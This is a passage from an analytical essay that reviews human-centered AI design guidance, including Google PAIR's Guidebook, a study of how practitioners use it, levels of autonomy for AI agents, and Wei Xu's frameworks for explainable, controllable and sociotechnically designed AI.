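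Most explanations will be partial, leaving out much of the computation as Riedl's rationales do, but they should describe something real about the system or its data. Öznur Özkurt of DeepMind Health told Google Design that her team had at first expected to show users the inner workings of its algorithms. The team found that, for eye disease, clinicians could make sense of a recommendation from the signs the model had detected in the image, such as lesions. PAIR makes an exception for software that governments use to sentence criminals, where it wants disclosure complete enough for a third party to reproduce the results.

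It is hard to show a model's confidence in a way users can act on. Novices using a plant-identification app may not know whether 80% is high enough to rely on before touching a plant, and hardly anyone would act differently at 87% than at 85.8%. When the model is unsure, a short list of likely plants may work better than a percentage because it prompts people to check for themselves.

### Feedback, control and errors

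Users teach a product through explicit feedback, such as a thumbs down, and implicit feedback, such as playing the next suggested song. PAIR wants teams to tell users how the product uses both kinds and when a correction will take effect. It also advises teams to increase automation only in small steps, when trust is high or errors do little harm.

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure* defines errors more broadly than engineers usually do. In a context error, the system works as intended but misjudges the situation, like a travel app that suggests fun activities to someone flying to Houston for a funeral. In a background error, neither the user nor the system detects that anything is wrong. Most of the 15 misses in the plant example would be background errors. A hiker who gets no warning has nothing to report through a feedback button, so the team needs its own tests to find these misses.

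After a failure, the easiest remedy is often to let the user take over. To do that, users need to know what is going on, what to do next and how to do it. For example, a navigation app that stops giving directions at rush hour in an unfamiliar city forces the driver to take over without this information.

Microsoft's advice from the same year, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, is more compact. Amershi, Weld and colleagues published it at CHI 2019. One of them, Kori Inkpen, was also an organizer of that year's *Where is the Human?* workshop. Microsoft's *Design Library overview* offers 18 guidelines with patterns and product examples, which designers can filter by type of AI. One guideline is to make clear why the system did what it did. A list like this is probably quicker for checking a finished design. The Guidebook is more useful for people new to AI because it also explains background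 such as precision and recall.

### What 31 practitioners did with it

The fullest evidence on how teams use the Guidebook comes from Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*. They interviewed 31 designers, UX researchers and product managers on 23 teams in 14 companies, for 30 to 60 minutes each. All 31 had used the Guidebook, and 16 worked at Google. Yildirim and colleagues could not recruit any engineers or data scientists.

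PAIR conducted the study, and Google paid for it. Viégas and Wattenberg were co-authors. Two of the five authors had helped develop industry guidelines, though those two did no interviewing. Google's legal department helped review and approve the manuscript. These ties are a reason to discount the praise somewhat, and they make the complaints more believable.

Practitioners used the Guidebook for product design, as the researchers had mainly expected, but they also taught with it. One gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers. Others valued it for giving them a vocabulary they could share with engineers. It also helped them win arguments. A product manager said that without principles, a discussion about a feature can come down to personal taste. When data scientists asked a UX researcher how far her interview findings generalized, she could point to the Guidebook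 and the academic literature. This is useful to a designer with little power, but the Guidebook persuades colleagues partly because it comes from Google, and they can't inspect the private studies behind it.

Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using the Guidebook as a benchmark. They wanted examples from their own field, and often from a narrow part of it. A designer working on medical diagnosis asked specifically for examples from medical imaging.

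The chapter on explainability and trust came up most often and the one on data least. Most participants worked with pretrained models, and only three of the 20 who were not in lead roles had helped collect the initial training data. "Trust" covered several problems. Some users didn't understand what a product could do, others understood but doubted that it would work, and in a few cases the output was biased or wrong. In those cases users were right to distrust the product, and a better explanation would not have fixed it.

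The main complaint was that the Guidebook gives too little help in choosing a problem. One data science team had worked on predicting when a search would finish loading its results, until user research showed that people only cared about the first three results. The product manager who described this found the opening chapter useful for framing problems. For others it came too late, because product managers who don't know what AI can do can't think of needs it might meet. Some teams had listed AI's capabilities, such as prediction and recommendation, and several started from user needs and existing models at the same time. This departs from PAIR's advice to start with the need.

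One designer's projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", so the designer seldom got to ask whether to use it at all. No guidebook can fix that unless designers join projects earlier.

Participants often reported that the advice had improved their products, but several had trouble measuring the effect. They tracked adoption, satisfaction or task completion, and wanted to know what level was good enough for launch. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test whether the advice improves products. Their participants had chosen to use the Guidebook and were describing past work from memory. A proper test might compare similar teams working with and without it. The researchers also mention factorial surveys, in which people judge descriptions of a product that differ in chosen details. This would take less work because nobody has to build the product first.

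### The newer principles and AI agents

Later work has taken up the complaint about choosing problems. Hutka (2024), in *Designing AI to Think With Us, Not For Us*, cites it and offers a framework and toolkit for generative AI. PAIR's own five principles deal with it only indirectly. They ask teams to:

- design for the appropriate level of user autonomy
- align AI with how people behave in the real world
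- keep developing safety measures as the technology and its uses change
- adapt the system with feedback
- create AI that enhances the parts of work and play that people enjoy

The principle on real-world behavior is of some use to teams with pretrained models. They may have no say in the training data, but they can still test the model on what their own users do. According to the principle on work and play, gains in efficiency "aren't always assured". That gives a product manager good reason to doubt a project but doesn't help them think of a better one. Practitioners had asked for more specific examples, but the principles are more general than the 2021 patterns. They also include no way to measure impact.

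The principle on autonomy is the most relevant to agents. In 2019, PAIR described a choice between automating a task and augmenting a person. It now also asks how expert the user is, how much effort it takes to steer the system, and what the user is willing to delegate. A traveler might let an agent search for hotels but prefer to pick one themselves and insist on approving the payment.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a finer scale for such choices in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each of their five levels gives the user a different role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a team could build a very capable agent and still have the user approve its actions.

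Some of the older advice fits agents badly. People can undo a photo filter, but not an email that someone has already read. Errors also accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right (again an invented figure), it gets all 20 right only about two-thirds of the time. Showing 98% beside every step would hide this. Users could approve each step, but that takes the effort they hoped to save, and after a dozen approvals they may stop reading. A sensible compromise is to ask for approval only before steps that are hard or impossible to reverse. The principle allows this, but each team still has to work out which steps those are and test whether users read what they approve.

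## Wei Xu's frameworks, from the 2019 article to the 2026 handbook chapter

Wei Xu first wrote for HCI professionals who work on AI products, an audience similar to the product teams Google's Guidebook addresses, and then widened the subject to companies, industries and societies. This work began with *Toward human-centered AI*, a five-page article in the July–August 2019 issue of the magazine *Interactions*. Xu was then a researcher at Intel and chaired a working group there on HCI and user experience.

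### Three waves and three kinds of design

Xu divides the history of AI into three waves. The first, from the 1950s to the 1970s, produced early symbolic programs and the beginnings of expert systems, which apply specialists' rules. The second, in the 1980s and 1990s, added statistical models for speech and translation. Deep learning, big data and fast computers started the third in 2006. Xu argues that the first two failed partly because the technology was immature and partly because they did not meet human needs, whereas the third has begun to solve practical problems for users.

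The two causes are hard to separate. A speech recognizer that gets every third word wrong won't meet users' needs, even if its makers studied those users carefully. Xu names no technically sound system from either wave that failed because it neglected people. The 2026 handbook chapter also changes the dates of the second wave to run from the 1990s into the 2010s, and still describes it as leaving needs unmet. But that period includes spam filters and web search, which many people found useful.

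The article's framework does not depend on this history. It has three parts, which Xu draws as a triangle:

- ethically aligned design, which avoids discrimination and does not replace people
- technology that reflects the depth of human intelligence
- human factors design, which makes AI explainable, comprehensible, useful and usable

Useful AI has functions that people need in real situations, and usable AI is easy to learn and operate. In a 2018 test that Xu cites, three leading voice assistants failed at every main type of complex task and managed only some simple ones.

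The parts overlap. For example, if AI should not replace human operators, HCI designers have to make sure that an operator can take over quickly in an emergency. In the later chapter, Xu writes that a project that neglects ethics may harm people, one that neglects human factors will be adopted by few, and one without good technology will lack innovation and won't scale. In 2019 the technology part meant making AI more like human intelligence, but the 2026 version lists robustness, security and data quality instead. This is an improvement, since a system can be useful to people without thinking like them.

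### Explainable to whom?

Xu's most useful distinction in 2019 was between explainable and comprehensible AI. Suppose a system uses a patient's records to predict how likely they are to have cancer. A data scientist may learn a lot from a chart of how much each variable added to the score, but the patient may not be able to tell from it what to ask the doctor. The chart makes the system explainable, but the system is comprehensible only if the people it is meant for understand the explanation.

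Researchers at the time mostly tried to visualize the learning process or develop algorithms that were easier to explain. Xu objected that both approaches relied on abstract graphics or statistics, which could complicate matters. The best-known program, run by the US defense research agency DARPA with 13 universities and institutes, also covered interfaces and psychological theories of explanation, but Xu had not yet found any well-researched results from it.

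Riedl wanted explanations in human terms, and Xu added that HCI professionals should test these explanations with the intended users, which AI researchers had mostly not done. Xu also asked these professionals to turn psychological theories of explanation into working models, look for situations where AI would be useful, write design standards and learn more about AI.

Some of their methods would have to change, because a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in a test. Designers can try out such a system before it is built by using a "Wizard of Oz" prototype, in which a hidden person plays the AI. They also need to plan how the division of work between person and machine will shift as the machine learns.

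### From one system to a society

Most of this advice concerns one system and its users. *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) extends it with sociotechnical theory, which dates from a study of British coal mines around 1950. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth found that new machinery had disrupted the miners' working relationships and morale. They concluded that an organization should design its technology and social arrangements together, a principle called joint optimization. Xu and Gao kept the principle but gave priority to human needs and authority, and applied it at four levels: the individual system, the organization, the ecosystem of connected systems, and society.

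Medical image recognition, one of Xu's examples, shows how the levels differ. At the first level, a radiologist needs to understand the system's output. The hospital has to decide where the system fits into its workflow and who checks the results. At the ecosystem level, the system has to work with other vendors' software, and society sets the laws on privacy and liability. Xu and Gao argue that good design at the first level cannot guarantee safety at the others. For example, two automated cars may each follow a sensible rule for giving way and still block each other at a junction.

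That argument is sound, but the framework built on it is untested. Xu and Gao developed it from a literature review, and they say that its nine design principles still need validation. Their case study applies the framework to human-centered AI in general, which produces another framework. They also leave open whether anyone should design the ecosystem and society directly, or whether these levels are only sources of requirements for the people who design products and organizations. The second option seems more realistic, because a hospital that adopts an image classifier can change its own workflow, but nobody is in a position to redesign society around the classifier.

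### From a principle to a number

By this time, human-centered AI had many concepts and few methods for applying them. Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, set out to supply the methods, and revised the paper for publication in 2025. They searched for work since 2018, found more than 200 publications and kept 125 after reading the abstracts. The framework has five components:

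- a hierarchy that turns broad goals into product requirements
- a taxonomy of 16 methods in five groups
- a process that adds human-centered work to every stage of AI development
- an approach to collaboration between disciplines
- design paradigms for the individual system, the ecosystem and society

They condensed the principles in the literature to eight: transparency, human control, ethical alignment, user experience, human-led collaboration, safety, accountability and sustainability. They grouped the methods in what they call an informal card-sorting exercise, with some categories fixed beforehand and others left open. They don't report who did the sorting or how far the sorters agreed, so the five groups are a convenient arrangement rather than a finding. The 2026 chapter has nine principles because it separates augmenting people from collaborating with them.

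The hierarchy is the most practical component, because it addresses the complaint that general guidelines are hard to apply. Each level is a means to the one above, and one principle usually leads to several requirements. For a car that shares the driving with a person, it might work like this:

| Level | Shared-driving example |
|---|---|
| Design goal | The car adds to the driver's abilities and does not replace the driver. |
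| Guiding principle | Human control: people can understand, influence and control the AI when necessary. |
| Design guideline | The driver stays aware enough of the road and the car's plans to take over. |
| Product requirement (all numbers illustrative) | The car asks for help at least 10 seconds ahead, by sight, sound and vibration. In a simulator, 95 of 100 drivers regain stable control in that time. If the driver does not respond, the car makes an emergency stop. |

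The top three rows follow the paper, which gives no measurable thresholds for the last row. The paper's only number for this car is in a sample message that the car will change lanes in five seconds.

Specifying a minimum warning time turns the principle into an engineering constraint. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 meters a second, so it must detect a blocked lane 300 meters ahead to give the driver 10 seconds' warning. If its sensors are reliable only to 200 meters, the driver gets 6.7 seconds. The engineers then have to fit better sensors or limit the speed to 72 km/h, at which the car takes 10 seconds to cover 200 meters. Without a specified time, a team could claim to respect human control at any speed. That time can't be derived from the hierarchy and has to come from research on how quickly drivers recover their attention.

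### A case study without a car

Shared driving is also the paper's case study. Xu and colleagues looked at cars that can do much of the driving but, they say, still need a person to take part. Drivers lose concentration, and a badly designed handover can leave them unsure who is in control. Some trust the car too much, while others override it when they shouldn't.

Xu and colleagues compared current designs with what their framework calls for, using published research, interviews and working sessions with industry experts, and derived high-level requirements. The car should explain its actions, for instance by telling the driver that it is changing lanes to avoid a slow vehicle. It should also let the driver accept or reject a suggested route, and monitor the driver's attention with eye tracking and grip sensors. For the framework's wider levels, they recommend that an operations center be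 able to take over a car that has lost control, and that regulators clarify liability and certify drivers' new skills.

These are reasonable suggestions, and a narrower study of the dashboard would probably have missed the operations center. But Xu and colleagues tested no built system with users. They call the findings preliminary and were still asking other stakeholders to validate them. They also started from the framework's assumptions, including the idea that driver and car are two "cognitive agents" working together. They then identified as one gap that current designs treat the car as a tool, and proposed treating it as a collaborator. They showed that a team can use the framework to produce requirements. Someone would have to build two versions of the car's interface and compare how safely drivers take over to find out whether those requirements are better than other people's.

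### Grading an organization

A company may have a good method but not use it. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (Winby and Xu, 2025) describes five stages that an organization can use to judge its progress. The 2026 chapter adds this model to the methodological framework as a sixth component.

| Stage | Typical practice | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Isolated efforts; projects start without user input | Share of stakeholders with training in human-centered AI |
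| 2. Developing | Interviews and basic usability tests on some projects | Differences in outcomes between demographic groups |
| 3. Defined | Standard procedures for user involvement and ethical review | Usability test results |
| 4. Managed | Users take part throughout; the company acts on its measurements | Ethics audit scores |
| 5. Optimizing | Users help design products; improvement is continuous | Number of product changes in response to feedback and ethical reviews |

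Winby and Xu add a procedure for redesigning the organization. A team first gets management's approval, then looks for points where work departs from what the company expects. Employees, managers and customers meet in a "design lab", usually for two or three sprints of two weeks, to develop prototypes and decide which tasks belong to people and which to AI. The company introduces the result in phases.

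This gives a manager a place to start, which a list of principles does not. However, several of the metrics measure activity rather than benefit. A company can train every employee and still sell a harmful product, and a bad product may need more changes than a good one. Progress through the procedure also counts toward maturity (one first-stage metric is the percentage of the start-up phase completed), so an organization that involves its users well in some other way could get a low grade. Companies would have more reason to trust the stages if researchers showed that companies at stage four make products that serve people better than companies at stage two do.

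### Tool or teammate?

Xu and Ben Shneiderman agree on much of this agenda. Both contributed to a 2023 paper by 26 experts, led by Shneiderman and Gavriel Salvendy, which Xu summarizes. It lists six grand challenges for human-centered AI: human well-being, responsible AI, privacy, human-centered design and evaluation, governance and oversight, and human-AI interaction. Xu and Shneiderman disagree about part of the last challenge.

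In 2019, Xu wrote that humans and machines "are teammates and collaborative partners now". In later work, Xu more cautiously described AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, because it can act on its own initiative and monitor its user. Xu's model therefore describes both the person and the machine as perceiving the situation, interpreting it and predicting what will happen next. Designers can then draw on research into human teams, for instance on how members keep a shared understanding of events and hand over tasks.

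Shneiderman fears that this way of thinking weakens human control. He rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less control, and thinks designers should often aim for a high degree of both. He proposes models in which it is clear who is responsible: powerful tools, remotely operated devices, appliances such as elevators that act alone within narrow limits, and control centers where people supervise automated systems.

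Xu accepts that the concern is valid and replies that people must keep leadership and final authority in any collaboration. That answers who should decide, but Shneiderman's objection is also about what people will do. Someone who thinks of a system as a partner may defer to it despite having final authority. Even people who doubt the system may not use their authority, as with the scholars who used PaperTrail. Xu's own chapter lists, among the risks of generative AI, that people lose meaningful control as they come to see AI as a collaborator.

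The shared-driving study calls for drivers to be the final controllers, yet one of its requirements has the car take full control if the driver is distracted. That may well be safer, but the driver does not have final authority at that moment. Xu could answer that people still have it, because engineers and regulators set the rule in advance. Xu would then have to specify which people hold authority, over what, and how much time they have to use it.

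The reply answers the objection in principle but doesn't address the practical risk. The two sides disagree less than the labels "teammate" and "tool" suggest, since by Xu's account Shneiderman can accept the teammate metaphor if people remain the final authority. Most of the requirements for the car, such as clear warnings and an easy override, would also suit a very good tool. An experiment could test what remains in dispute by giving two groups of drivers the same car, describing it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and comparing how often each group takes over in time.

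### If machines can do more than Xu expected

In the 2026 chapter, Xu also endorses the argument that machines, however advanced, cannot fully replicate higher human cognition, so developing machine intelligence in isolation leads to a bottleneck. The proposed solution is hybrid intelligence, in which people contribute creativity, intuition and ethical judgment while AI contributes computation and pattern recognition.

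Mathematics is a good test, because few people would deny that finding a difficult proof takes higher cognition. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and repeatedly improves programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. People set the problem and the test for success, and the system came up with the method. By 2026, AI had also found proofs of major open problems. In all these cases, AI supplied ideas that Xu's division of labor assigns to people.

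These results are strong evidence against the bottleneck, but they do not refute the premise as worded, because "fully" also covers empathy and moral judgment, and a proof is much easier to check than a decision about a patient's care. They also make it unsafe to assume, as Winby and Xu do, that automation should handle repetitive and computational tasks while people keep judgment, creativity and problem-solving. The 2019 advice holds up better because Xu already expected the division of work to change as machines learned.

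Much of the rest does not depend on the premise. Patients need explanations they can understand, however capable the system is. Teams still have to find out what users want and turn principles into testable requirements, and organizations still have to answer for the harm their products do. The case for human authority over goals also holds if it rests on people's right to decide matters that affect them, rather than on a claim that they always decide better.

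Human control over each action is harder to defend as a general rule. The example requirement for the car assumes that a driver with 10 seconds' warning can handle what the car cannot. If tests showed that drivers did worse than an automatic stop, the car should stop first, and people would exercise their authority earlier, when they chose the destination and set the rules for stopping.
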